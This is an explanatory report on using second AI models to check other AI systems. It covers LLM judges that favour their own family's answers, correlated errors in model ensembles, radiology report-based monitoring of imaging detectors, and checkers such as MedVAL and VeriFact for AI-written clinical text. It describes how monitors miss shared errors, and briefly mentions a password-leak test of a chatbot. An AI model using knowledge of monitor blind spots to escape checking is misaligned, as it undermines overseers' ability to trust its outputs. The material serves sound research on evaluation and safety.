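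Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accurate models deserve higher scores and also tend to resemble a good judge, so the researchers controlled for accuracy. Correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% right against 41%.

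*Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out in its review of this research that bias is hard to separate from quality, since a model may rate its own family's answers highly because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tries to separate the two by using the verdicts of three other models as the standard, and finds that response style and the data used in the later stages of training both influence the bias. But those three models may have biases of their own.

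*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by looking only at wrong answers, which a checker should never accept. It tested six fairly small models on five sets of questions about medical images. When asked to check their own answers in a fresh session, the models accepted 71% of the wrong ones.

Each model also judged the other five models' errors without knowing which model had made them. After the researchers adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were to the others, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was the checker's own. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of how well models check difficult mathematics, shows why the second adjustment matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at spotting errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so those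 errors may have been hard to spot.

Hiding the proposed answer from the checker does not solve the problem. When Jin and colleagues had the models answer the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, the new answer was the same as or compatible with the old one in 79% of cases.

### The argument for merging the two models

If a checker can predict from an X-ray that the primary model will misread it, the developers could use the same information to improve the primary model. Evidently AI, a company that makes monitoring software, raised this objection to "watchdog" models in *Can you build a machine learning model to monitor another model?* (2021). It argues that, apart from faulty data, a model makes errors for one of two reasons. The data may contain too little information, in which case the errors have no pattern and a checker has nothing to learn. Or the model may fail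 to use information in the data, in which case the developers should retrain it. A checker with the same inputs as the retrained model would only repeat its errors.

This is a good argument against a checker when one team controls the primary model and has all the data. The error estimators described earlier worked partly because the researchers had removed most of the training data for certain groups. A developer who had that data would do better to train the primary model on it than to build a checker.

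A hospital that buys its software can't retrain it, and Evidently AI makes an exception for models that belong to a third party or that regulations prevent anyone from changing. The hospital may also have data that the vendor lacked, such as labelled scans from its own machines and patients. A checker may receive information about the individual case that the primary model never gets, such as a written report or a later test result.

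The last reply is that checking can be easier than producing an answer. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 language models on nine kinds of task. They measured a checker's benefit as the share of correct answers among those it accepted minus the share among all answers. The benefit was greater for Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than for questions that test knowledge. A completed Sudoku grid is quick to check against the rules, but confirming a fact from memory takes the same knowledge as supplying it. Checking a reading of a medical image is usually more like confirming a fact.

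Jin and colleagues made the medical check somewhat easier. The model first answers the question again, and if the two answers differ, it identifies a visual detail that would distinguish them. It then looks for that detail in the image in a fresh session, without seeing either answer. In a first test, the model withdrew its approval from 23.9% of the wrong answers it had accepted and from 12.1% of the right ones. A developed version, MirageCheck, accepted wrong answers 14.6 percentage points less often than the best method that ignored the proposed answer.

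In the first test, 2,809 of the 3,873 withdrawals, or 73%, were correct. But more than half of the answers the models had accepted were wrong, which made any withdrawal more likely to be correct. If only 5% of the accepted answers had been wrong, and the models had withdrawn right and wrong answers at the same rates, about one withdrawal in eleven would have been correct.

### Ways of making a checker different

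The easiest way to get a checker that differs from the primary model is to choose one from another model family, meaning a group of related models that usually come from one developer. Lu and colleagues found that these checkers helped most, relatives of the primary model helped less, and models checking themselves helped least. The more two models' solutions resembled each other, the more wrong answers the checker accepted. Models that were better at solving problems tended to accept more wrong answers from themselves and their relatives, but slightly fewer from other families. Strong models from different families can therefore still be useful for checking one another, even though strong models' errors are more alike than those of weak models.

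Pairing models from different families can have little effect on how often they make the same mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to get verdicts from 15 models on whether claims were true. They then counted how often both models in a pair accepted a false claim. With one type of probe, choosing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share was slightly higher for mixed pairs (8.9%) than for pairs from the same family (8.4%).

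Only about half of the shared errors came from the formula's correlation term, and the rest came from the product of the two error rates. A less accurate checker from another family can therefore lose as much from its higher error rate as it gains from lower correlation. Across all pairs, the second model exposed only about 40% of the more accurate model's errors.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviewers on 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude Opus 4.6, which contained 150 planted errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not significantly outperform two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come more from GPT-5.4's ability than from its difference from Claude. A review by the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash was no better than one by Claude.

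There is less evidence on whether training models on different data reduces the errors they share. Gorbett and colleagues trained the two probes in a pair on separate halves of the data, and shared errors did not fall. This was a weak test, because the underlying language models stayed the same. The Stanford researchers also kept the training scans of their five networks separate from those of the open-source bleed detector, but they did not measure the effect. Training on scans from a different hospital might make more of a difference, but neither experiment tested that.

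Giving the checker different inputs has a stronger rationale, because a checker with its own sensor does not depend on the features that misled the primary model. For example, the laser-based monitor in the simulated car described earlier prevented most of the neural driver's crashes in light traffic. Similarly, a source text can give a language model checker facts that it would otherwise have to remember. Lu and colleagues' checkers did poorly on knowledge questions, which suggests that a source text should help, but the experiment did not test this because the checkers had no documents. Fixed rules also avoid repeating a model's learned mistakes, but they catch only the problems their writers foresaw.

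Whatever the design, a hospital can measure shared errors directly if it has enough cases with known answers. For cases without known answers, Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial measure based on contradictions. They give both models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error, which can be counted without knowing the right answer. This count is only a minimum, because the method can't distinguish two models that accept only the false statement from two that accept only the true one. In three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, while the minimum the method could prove was 2% to 11%.

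### Adding more checkers of the same kind

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a larger panel adds. Nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The ground truth was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts *k* correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

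*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

This gives 2.2 votes for nine models, only slightly more than the 2.0 it gives for five. Adding models cannot raise the number above 1/*r*, or about 2.6. Similarly, in the brain-bleed study, the score for catching errors stopped improving at four networks.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two further datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree. But people's votes were less correlated than the models' votes. By a similar estimate, ten people were equivalent to four to six independent voters. Changing the wording of the instructions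 barely changed the correlation between models, but asking them to reason step by step raised it to 0.46.

Correlations between pairs can also understate how often a whole group fails. For example, suppose three models answer four questions and each gets two wrong. Model A fails on questions 1 and 2, and model B on 1 and 3. If model C fails on 1 and 4, all three are wrong on question 1. If C fails on 2 and 3 instead, the three are never all wrong on the same question. Yet every pair shares exactly one error in both cases, so the correlations between pairs are identical.

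*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed together more often than the correlations between pairs of models predicted. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, compared with a predicted rate of just over 2%. The count is small, but no vote among the models could have produced the right answer to those problems. Models that all fail on an open-ended problem may still give different wrong answers, and a checker could notice the disagreement.

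Repeated checks by one model can still help when its verdicts vary at random. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026), six copies of a model voted on each answer. If fewer than four approved, the system generated a new answer and held another vote. On a mathematics problem where a user insisted on a wrong solution, the share of wrong answers fell from 62% to 15.6%, at 6.6 times the cost of an unchecked answer. In a test of whether a customer-service chatbot would reveal a password, failures fell from 22% to 3.2%.

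In principle, more votes can push the failure rate as low as the operator likes, as long as the checkers approve some good answer more often than any bad one. If they approve a bad answer most often, more votes make the system more likely to accept it.

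## Language models that compare an imaging tool with the radiologist's report

Radiologists usually read a scan themselves even when an AI tool has already analysed it, so a hospital can check the tool's results against their reports without buying or training another imaging model. A language model extracts the finding from each report, and a program compares it with the tool's result. The check is retrospective because the radiologist has to write the report first.

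### How the comparison works

A brain-bleed detector, for example, analyses a CT scan and sends its result to a database. The radiologist reads the scan, often with the detector's result on the screen, and writes a report that includes an "impression", a short summary of the conclusions. Software then passes the report to a language model with a question. ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, a guide to the American College of Radiology's monitoring registry, gives the sample question "In the report above, does the radiologist report intracranial hemorrhage?" The model answers "positive" or "negative", and combining its answer with the detector's result gives four possible outcomes.

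| | Radiologist reports a bleed | Radiologist reports no bleed |
|---|---|---|
| Detector positive | Agreement | Possible false positive |
| Detector negative | Possible missed bleed | Agreement |

The hospital counts these outcomes over weeks and months. Older text-analysis software could do the same job only if its programmers anticipated every way of phrasing a finding. Asking radiologists to confirm each AI result often meets resistance, according to *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*. In a 2024 joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies accepted the final report as a substitute for the correct answer.

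Overall agreement is a poor measure when the condition is rare. *Monitoring AI Performance After Deployment* (Maehara, Guyant and colleagues, 2025) compared a detector of blood clots in the lungs with the reports on 23,319 CT scans, and the two agreed on 98.8% of them. But a tool that never reported a clot would have agreed on about 98%. A more informative measure was the share of the detector's positive results that were correct, which was 84.9% on scans ordered to look for clots and only 50% on scans ordered for other reasons.

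### A bleed detector in 37 practices

The largest test of the method, *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* (Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues, 2025), covered 332,809 head scans from 37 US radiology practices between December 2023 and May 2024. Aidoc's detector reported a bleed on 13,569 of them, or 4%. Radiologists reviewed a random sample of 200 of these positive scans to establish the ground truth. The published accuracy figures for the language model, ChatGPT-4 Turbo, come from the reports on those 200 scans.

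ChatGPT-4 Turbo extracted the finding correctly from 199 of the 200 reports. Carey, in *Investigators test ChatGPT-4 Turbo for radiology AI monitoring*, counts 120 correct positives and 79 correct negatives. The model missed one bleed, which the radiologist had described as an evolving fluid collection of mixed density.

The detector did much worse, with the extracted findings agreeing with it on only 60% of the scans. Carey's percentages for the disagreements correspond to about 72 false positives by the detector, 7 real bleeds that the radiologists had missed, and the one extraction error. So about 36% of the detector's positive results were wrong, whereas a hospital that relied on the extracted findings alone would have estimated 40%.

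Rohren and colleagues also found that, after adjustment for other factors, the odds that a positive result was false were almost seven times as high on Philips scanners as on others. If one in three positive results from other scanners were false, for example, nearly four in five from Philips scanners would be. Image artifacts raised the odds almost fourfold. False positives were much less common on scans where the brain was visibly displaced or compressed, which often happens with large bleeds. These ratios are rough because there were so few false positives to analyse, but a hospital could use them to decide which scanners to investigate first.

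The review could not show how many bleeds the detector missed, because all 200 scans came from the top row of the table above. If 64% of the 13,569 positive results were right, the detector found roughly 8,700 bleeds. *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software* reports that earlier studies found its sensitivity to be between 88.7% and 96.2%. At those rates, it would have missed about 340 to 1,100 bleeds among the other 319,000 scans. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* found sensitivities from 68% to 100% for other products.

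The same limit applies to the 93.6% sensitivity that Rohren and colleagues report for radiologists working with Aidoc. That figure is the share of bleeds the radiologists found on scans that the detector had already marked positive.

### Including the negative results

To estimate how many bleeds a tool misses, a hospital also has to check the radiologists' reports on scans the tool marked negative. Researchers at Emory University did this for two commercial detectors, using a small language model on their own computers (Dapamede, Khosravi and colleagues, 2024, *Beyond FDA Clearance*). They covered 14,637 head scans and 8,966 scans for lung clots, and compared the results with the figures the manufacturers had submitted to the FDA.

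| | Sensitivity at Emory | Sensitivity in FDA clearance | Specificity at Emory | Specificity in FDA clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung clots | 80.3% | 93.0% | 98.0% | 93.7% |
| Brain bleeds | 92.2% | 93.6% | 90.3% | 92.3% |

(Sensitivity here has its ordinary medical meaning. Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the detector correctly calls negative.)

The clot detector missed about one clot in five, compared with one in fourteen in the clearance study. But it produced fewer false positives than in that study, so checking only its positive results would have made it look better than expected. Both detectors were least sensitive in outpatients, at 77.5% for clots and 87.4% for bleeds. Dapamede and colleagues found no such differences by race, ethnicity, age or sex.

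### RADAR at Thomas Jefferson University

A hospital can build such a system from standard parts. Flanders, Lakhani and colleagues describe a prototype at Thomas Jefferson University in Philadelphia in *RADAR (Real-time AI Data Assessment and Reporting)*. It has four components: a receiver for the detector's results, a database, a group of language models that interpret reports, and a program that calculates the statistics. An administrator can follow the detector's performance on a web page and open the cases where it disagrees with the report. A script collects the finished reports once a day, so despite the "real-time" in its name, RADAR does not check results before the radiologist uses them.

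The prototype in *Practical Use of LLMs to Adjudicate Radiology Reports to Assess Performance* (Flanders, Lakhani and colleagues, 2025) took the majority answer from five small open models. In nine months it processed about 16,000 scans from 18 hospitals. The models often disagreed. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.14 to 0.78. Flanders and colleagues also compared the majority answer with a human reading of 390 reports. Agreement was 0.68, and it rose to 0.75 when they dropped the two weakest models.

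The full study, *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, appeared in *npj Health Systems* in May 2026. It used nine language models, including GPT-4o, to check Viz.ai's bleed detector on 29,766 scans. Two radiologists read 1,726 of the scan reports, mainly ones where the language models' vote disagreed with the detector. In 236 of these (14%), the radiologists could not tell whether the report described a bleed. Some reports gave too little information, for example noting only "no change" from an earlier scan.

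On the other 1,490 reports, the two best models, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o, were right 79% and 78% of the time. This is far below the 99.5% in the 37-practice study, but the researchers here had deliberately picked difficult cases. Some errors also came from the prompt, because the instructions mentioned "intracranial" bleeding without excluding scalp injuries, and the models often counted scalp bruises as bleeds inside the skull. Newer language models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but they could not recover information that the radiologist left out.

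The researchers then scored the detector against four combinations of language models.

| Language models used as the reference | Detector's sensitivity | Share of its positive results that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Three best models | 53% | 62% |
| All nine models | 50% | 71% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51% | 59% |
| Eight open models | 46% | 74% |

The detector's results were the same in every row. A hospital that switched from GPT-4o to the eight open models would see the last figure rise by 15 percentage points and might conclude that the detector had improved. It could avoid this mistake by running the new language models on old reports before comparing months.

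The sensitivities may also be too low, because bleeds are rare and even a low rate of extraction errors can add many false bleeds relative to the real ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show a bleed and the language model wrongly extracts a bleed from 2% of the other 950 reports. That adds 19 false bleeds. A perfect detector would appear to miss all 19, and its measured sensitivity would be 72%.

The study concludes that a group of language models is more reliable than a single one. Its main evidence is that the detector agreed more closely with each group than with GPT-4o alone. But closer agreement with the detector does not mean that the group interpreted the reports correctly. On the reports that people had read, the vote of the eight open models was right 65% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-4o. That comparison put the vote at a disadvantage, since the researchers had chosen most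 of those reports because the vote and the detector disagreed on them.

### When the report is wrong

ACR calls the extracted finding "surrogate ground truth" because a language model inferred it and no radiologist labelled it. Even a perfect language model can only extract what the radiologist wrote, including any mistakes.

*AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment* compared routine reports with a separate reference standard on 495 scans of patients treated for stroke. The radiologists missed 16 of the 197 bleeds and reported bleeds on 11 of the 298 scans without one. A hospital that scored a perfect detector against these reports would have counted 16 false positives and 11 missed bleeds. The AI tool in the study found 189 of the bleeds and the radiologists found 181, so some of the tool's apparent errors would have been correct results.

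Errors of this kind at least show up as disagreements, which a person can review. At Radiology Partners, the company behind the 37 practices, language models monitor all the AI tools in use. The company's director of clinical AI said in Radiology Business' *How Radiology Partners is using large language models to monitor AI deployment* that human review helps separate the AI's errors from mistakes in the reports.

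Errors that the detector and the radiologist share are harder to find, and the detector can cause them. If a radiologist accepts a false positive, the report confirms it and the monitor counts it as correct. If a false negative reassures a radiologist, who then overlooks a faint bleed, the monitor counts that result as correct too. A detector will therefore appear more accurate at a hospital whose radiologists rely on it more. In the RADAR study, the radiologists could see every AI result when they dictated their reports.

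Reviewing disagreements cannot correct this. The hospital would also need to have some of the cases where the detector and the first report agreed reread, preferably by radiologists who cannot see either result. That takes radiologists' time, but a modest random sample would let the hospital estimate how many errors the comparison misses.

The method stops working if radiologists no longer write the reports. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers this problem for software that would report normal X-rays by itself in the UK, and suggests that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that the AI has called normal.

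### Detecting drift and comparing hospitals

Comparing a tool with radiologists' reports can reveal a change even though the reports contain errors. If radiologists' errors stay at about the same level, a sudden rise in disagreements suggests that something else has changed, such as a scanner or the mix of patients. A gradual or sudden loss of accuracy after a tool enters use is called drift. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes a method from manufacturing for detecting it, in which the hospital calculates the normal range of variation and investigates when the figures fall outside that range.

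*Using a Large Language Model for Postdeployment Monitoring of FDA-Approved Artificial Intelligence* covered 11,999 scans for lung clots and defined drift as a disagreement rate above the 95% confidence interval for seven days in a row. According to a summary on Aidoc's website, a 2–3% fall in the detector's specificity made disagreements two to three times as common, and the system could detect the fall within about three weeks. The summary's other figures imply a smaller rise, because disagreements normally occurred on 31 of every 1,000 scans and a fall of three percentage points in specificity would add about 27 per 1,000.

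A loss of sensitivity would be much harder to notice. Only 10.7% of the patients had a clot, so a drop of three percentage points in sensitivity would add about 3 disagreements per 1,000 scans. This kind of monitor is therefore slowest to detect a rise in missed clots, which is the more dangerous fault.

The other use is comparing hospitals. ACR's registry, Assess-AI, shows each hospital how often its AI results agree with its radiologists' reports, alongside national figures and those of similar facilities. In 2026 it covered a dozen uses of AI, from brain bleeds to breast density, according to The ICE Community (2026). A low agreement rate could mean that the tool performs badly on local scanners, that the hospital has more patients with the condition, or that its radiologists write less explicit reports. Staff have to examine individual cases to find out, and the registry provides software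 for doing so locally.

### Checking a scan before there is a report

A comparison with the report comes too late to help the radiologist read the scan, so at best it lets the hospital correct a mistake afterwards. In the lung-clot study, the system issued alerts for 29 scans on which the detector had found a clot, the report had not mentioned one and the radiologist had not engaged with the detector's result. Four of those patients did have a clot. The system cannot help a patient whose clot both the detector and the radiologist missed, because it issues an alert only when the two disagree.

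However, old reports can help to check new scans immediately. The Stanford monitor that looks for overlooked bleeds compares a new scan with the detector's correct past negatives, and it needs reports only during development. As Carey described in the conference preview, the researchers collected 4,648 head scans and used a language model to extract the findings from the reports. They checked its output against labels made by hand. They also used the reports to retrain an existing vision-language model, which relates images to text. This training needed no structured labels.

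To compare a new scan with the past ones, the monitor averages the cosine distances between their embeddings. For two embeddings *a* and *b*, the distance is

1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

which is zero when they point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The calculation needs only the image and the detector's result, so the hospital could run it before the radiologist reads the scan. The five-network ensemble can also do this, but it needs labelled scans for training.

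Mistakes in the old reports may still affect the monitor. If the researchers relied on those reports to decide which past scans had no bleed, the normal group would include any scan with a bleed that both the radiologist and the detector missed. A new scan with a similar bleed would then lie closer to the normal group, and the monitor would be less likely to flag it.

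## Language models that check clinical text written by AI

Hospitals have begun using language models to draft discharge summaries, which tell a patient's next doctors what happened during a hospital stay. A doctor reads and signs each draft, so in principle a person checks every one. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a small pilot of such a tool at Sequoia Hospital. It reports that the drafts were safe, with rare errors, and that doctors felt much less burnt out but saved only a modest amount of time.

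Other tests have found far more errors. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) examined GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits. Only 33% had no errors, 42% contained invented information and 47% left out something clinically relevant. Most of the errors were minor, with an average harm score of 0.57 out of 7, but three could have caused permanent harm or worse. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones probably do better.

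### How often doctors miss the errors

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial that measured the effect of doctors' review on AI-drafted discharge documents in a paediatric emergency department. Researchers randomised 153 children to documents that were either assembled from standard templates or drafted by an open-weight language model on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 of the children, 58 of whom had AI drafts.

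Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts before signing. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had spelled out wrongly. The numbers are small, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance. A doctor who has just seen the child will probably notice an event that never happened, but may miss a wrong expansion because it is a plausible medical phrase where the doctor expects one. The trial's raters judged that no discrepancy in the final records had serious consequences, and families understood both kinds of document equally well.

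Two trials, which tested AI advice rather than summaries, suggest that wrong text can also mislead a reader who is trying to judge it. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) reports on a trial published in *NEJM AI* in April 2026, in which all the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Accuracy was 76% among those who received error-prone recommendations from a language model, compared with 90% in the control group. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes the other trial, which gave AI explanations to 111 medical students. Misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, and correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy.

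An invented example shows what a checker of summaries would have to catch. A doctor's note reads "Hx MS, new AF, start warfarin". AF is atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and warfarin prevents the blood clots it can cause. MS here means mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, as a heart scan elsewhere in the record confirms. The language model writes:

*The patient, who has multiple sclerosis, was started on warfarin for atrial fibrillation.*

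The drug and the reason for it are right, and "MS" very often means multiple sclerosis, so a busy doctor could easily sign this. The patient's next doctor would then read about a neurological disease the patient does not have, and would not learn about the damaged valve.

### MedVAL: grading the risk of a text

*Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) presents MedVAL, a method from Stanford for training language models to check clinical text written by AI. The trained model compares the AI-written text with its source and lists factual inconsistencies, including invented claims, omissions and statements that sound more or less certain than the source. It then assigns the text one of four risk levels.

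| Level | Risk | What should happen to the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | No expert review needed |
| 2 | Low | Expert review optional |
| 3 | Moderate | An expert must review it |
| 4 | High | An expert must rewrite it |

Levels 1 and 2 count as safe to use, and levels 3 and 4 count as a flag. If the checker were given the note, the heart scan and the sentence about multiple sclerosis, it should list the diagnosis as an error. It should also choose at least level 3, because the mistake could affect later treatment.

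Training a checker requires many texts with known errors, and having physicians label thousands of them is too expensive. Aali and colleagues had GPT-4o produce the errors instead. For each source, the training set has a clean output and a version that GPT-4o degraded by a randomly chosen amount δ of 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. They instructed GPT-4o to add subtle inconsistencies that were unlikely to influence a clinical decision when δ was 0.33, and errors that could lead to an unsafe decision when δ was 1.

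GPT-4o then acted as a validator and graded both versions on the same scale. If *a* is its grade for the clean version and *b* its grade for the degraded one, the researchers calculated

*D* = *a*² + (*b* − δ)² + (*b* − *a* − δ)².

The first two terms are zero if both grades are right, and the third is zero if the gap between them is right. The largest possible *D* is 6, so 1 − *D*/6 gives a score between 0 and 1. The researchers kept examples that scored at least 0.9, which allows for a small mistake. If the validator grades the clean version correctly and is one level off on the degraded one, the score is 0.96. If it is two levels off, the score drops to 0.85 and the example is discarded.

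The filter kept 1,131 of 2,000 examples, and the researchers trained the checkers on those. Physicians had helped to define the risk levels but had labelled none of the training examples. Smaller models learned more from the filtered examples than from the full set. For the smallest, Llama-3.2-3B, the F1 score for choosing the right risk level was 42.9% with the filter and 33.4% without it. (F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are right.)

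When GPT-4o inserts an error and then fails to detect it, the two grades disagree with δ and the filter may discard the example. The training set therefore probably contains few of the errors that GPT-4o tends to miss, which are the ones a hospital most needs a checker to catch.

### How MedVAL performed

For the test, 12 physicians graded 840 AI-written texts from six tasks:

- answers to patients' questions about medicines
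- one-line versions of patients' health queries
- summaries of radiology findings
- radiology conclusions in plain language
- Spanish translations of hospital summaries
- notes based on conversations between doctor and patient

The last three tasks did not appear in the training data. The researchers again instructed the writing model to include errors of random severity, but didn't tell the physicians which texts had them. The writing model often did not follow its instructions exactly, so the texts contained both planted and natural errors.

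Aali and colleagues tested ten models without special training and retested five of them after training. Those five had the following results on the safe-or-unsafe decision.

| Checker | Unsafe texts flagged, before → after training | Safe texts flagged, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9% → 92% | 4% → 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% → 79% | 35% → 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% → 84% | 36% → 25% |
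| GPT-4o Mini | 78% → 85% | 19% → 17% |
| GPT-4o | 84% → 79% | 14% → 9% |

The paper's main result is that training raised the average F1 score for this decision from 66% to 83%. Most of that rise came from Llama-3.2-3B, which flagged almost nothing before training. The average for the other four models rose from 79% to 83%.

After training, GPT-4o raised fewer false alarms but missed 21% of the unsafe texts, up from 17%, and its overall accuracy barely changed. A hospital that cared most about missed errors would have done better with the version from before this training. The 8% improvement reported for GPT-4o in the abstract is on the harder task of choosing among four risk levels, where its F1 score rose from 54.5% to 58.7%.

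The method is more useful for small models that a hospital can run on its own computers, without sending patients' records to an outside company. Training cut Qwen3-4B's false alarms by almost a third, while its sensitivity stayed about the same. The researchers have released the trained model as MedVAL-4B.

Several physicians graded 90 of the 840 texts. The researchers compared GPT-4o with one of these physicians, picked at random, by scoring both against the majority grade. GPT-4o met the researchers' criterion for being no worse than the physician, with a margin of five percentage points of F1. The comparison slightly favoured the physicians, because their own grades helped to set the standard. But the sample was small, with only 15 texts from each task.

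The physicians agreed well with one another on those texts. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.85 for the four levels and 0.75 for safe or unsafe. It was lowest, at 0.56, for the one-line versions of patients' queries, and the trained GPT-4o also did worst on that task. Physicians can't give a checker a clear standard for this task if they disagree about what a short question may leave out.

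A hospital should expect a much larger share of flags to be false alarms than in the test. Judging by the published figures, about 56% of the test texts were unsafe, so nearly nine in ten of the untrained GPT-4o's flags were correct. If only 50 of 1,000 drafts were unsafe, the same checker would flag 42 of them along with 132 safe ones, and only about one in four of its flags would be correct. For MedVAL-4B, about one in seven would be correct.

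Performance may also fall on other kinds of errors. On MEDEC, a separate test of finding and correcting errors in medical text, the trained GPT-4o was right 63.3% of the time, up from 58.0% before training. Newer language models would probably do better on both tests.

### VeriFact: checking each claim against the record

MedVAL reads the whole source at once. The longest sources in its test were conversations, which averaged about 1,500 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the record of a long hospital stay can run to hundreds of notes. VeriFact, another Stanford system, searches the record for the parts relevant to each claim (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025). The sentence about multiple sclerosis can serve as an example of how it works.

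1. A language model splits the sentence into claims that each state one fact. Here they are that the patient has multiple sclerosis, that the patient was started on warfarin, and that the warfarin was for atrial fibrillation.
2. The same model splits all the notes in the patient's record into facts in the same way. A database stores them with the date and type of each note.
3. For each claim, a search finds the most relevant facts, up to 50, by comparing both meaning and wording. Another model puts them in order of relevance.
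4. The language model compares the claim with those facts and gives a verdict with a short explanation. "Supported" means that the record fully backs the claim. "Not Supported" means that the record contradicts it or backs only part of it, and "Not Addressed" means that the record doesn't mention it.

VeriFact should find both claims about warfarin supported. Its verdict on the multiple sclerosis claim depends on what the search returns. The model may accept the claim if it sees only the note with "Hx MS", but it has good reason to reject it if the search also returns the scan report with the words "mitral stenosis". Chung and colleagues found that the number of retrieved facts affected VeriFact's accuracy more than any other setting they varied. Accuracy was still rising at 50 facts, the most their hardware could handle.

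In one example from the VeriFact paper, an AI-written summary stated that a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct had been put on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. According to nursing notes, the tube was for a procedure. VeriFact marked the claim as not supported, citing this discrepancy.

Splitting the text into claims can introduce errors. One summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and then several conditions that the tests had ruled out, including an infection around the eye. The language model wrote that the heart ultrasound had found no infection around the eye, although a heart ultrasound can't detect one.

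### How VeriFact compares with clinicians

Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on the records of 100 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston hospital. For each patient, they used the summary a doctor originally wrote and a new one written by a language model. They split both summaries into single claims and, separately, into whole sentences, which gave 13,290 statements. Three clinicians from a group of 25 labelled each statement, and the majority label became the ground truth. Additional physicians settled the cases in which all three disagreed.

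The labelling took 1,618 hours, about two and a half minutes per label. At that speed, a clinician would need more than an hour to check a summary with 30 claims, which is why doctors don't check drafts this way before signing them.

VeriFact's best agreement with the ground truth, 92.7%, is not directly comparable with the highest agreement between clinicians, 88.5%. The abstract compares them and suggests that VeriFact is better than the average clinician at this task, but the first figure is for whole sentences and the second is for single claims. The clinicians were also compared with each other, while VeriFact was compared with the majority vote, which is easier to agree with because it removes individual slips.

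The published figures allow a rough estimate of how often an individual clinician agreed with the majority. When two clinicians outvote a third, only one of the three pairs agrees, but two of the three clinicians match the majority. The last column below gives the resulting estimate for the AI-written summaries, as a range because the number of three-way splits is uncertain.

| Unit | Two clinicians with each other | VeriFact with the majority | One clinician with the majority (estimate) |
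|---|---|---|---|
| Single claims | 88.5% | 88.8% | 92–94% |
| Whole sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% | 90–92% |

By this estimate, VeriFact matched the clinicians on whole sentences and did somewhat worse on single claims. The estimate favours the clinicians, because each one's own vote counts towards the majority. The final version of the study appeared in *NEJM AI* in December 2025. Open Source For You's *Open VeriFact-BHC From Stanford Sets New Standard For Verifying Clinical AI Text* gives that version's figure as 93.2%, again compared with 88.5% for clinicians.

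Overall agreement is also a poor measure of how well VeriFact finds errors, because most claims in the AI-written summaries were supported and a checker that approved everything would agree with the clinicians most of the time. The clinicians rarely agreed on which claims were wrong. Among single claims from AI-written summaries that at least one clinician labelled "Not Supported", pairs of clinicians gave the same label only 34% of the time. A two-to-one split on every such claim would give 33%, so all three can rarely have agreed.

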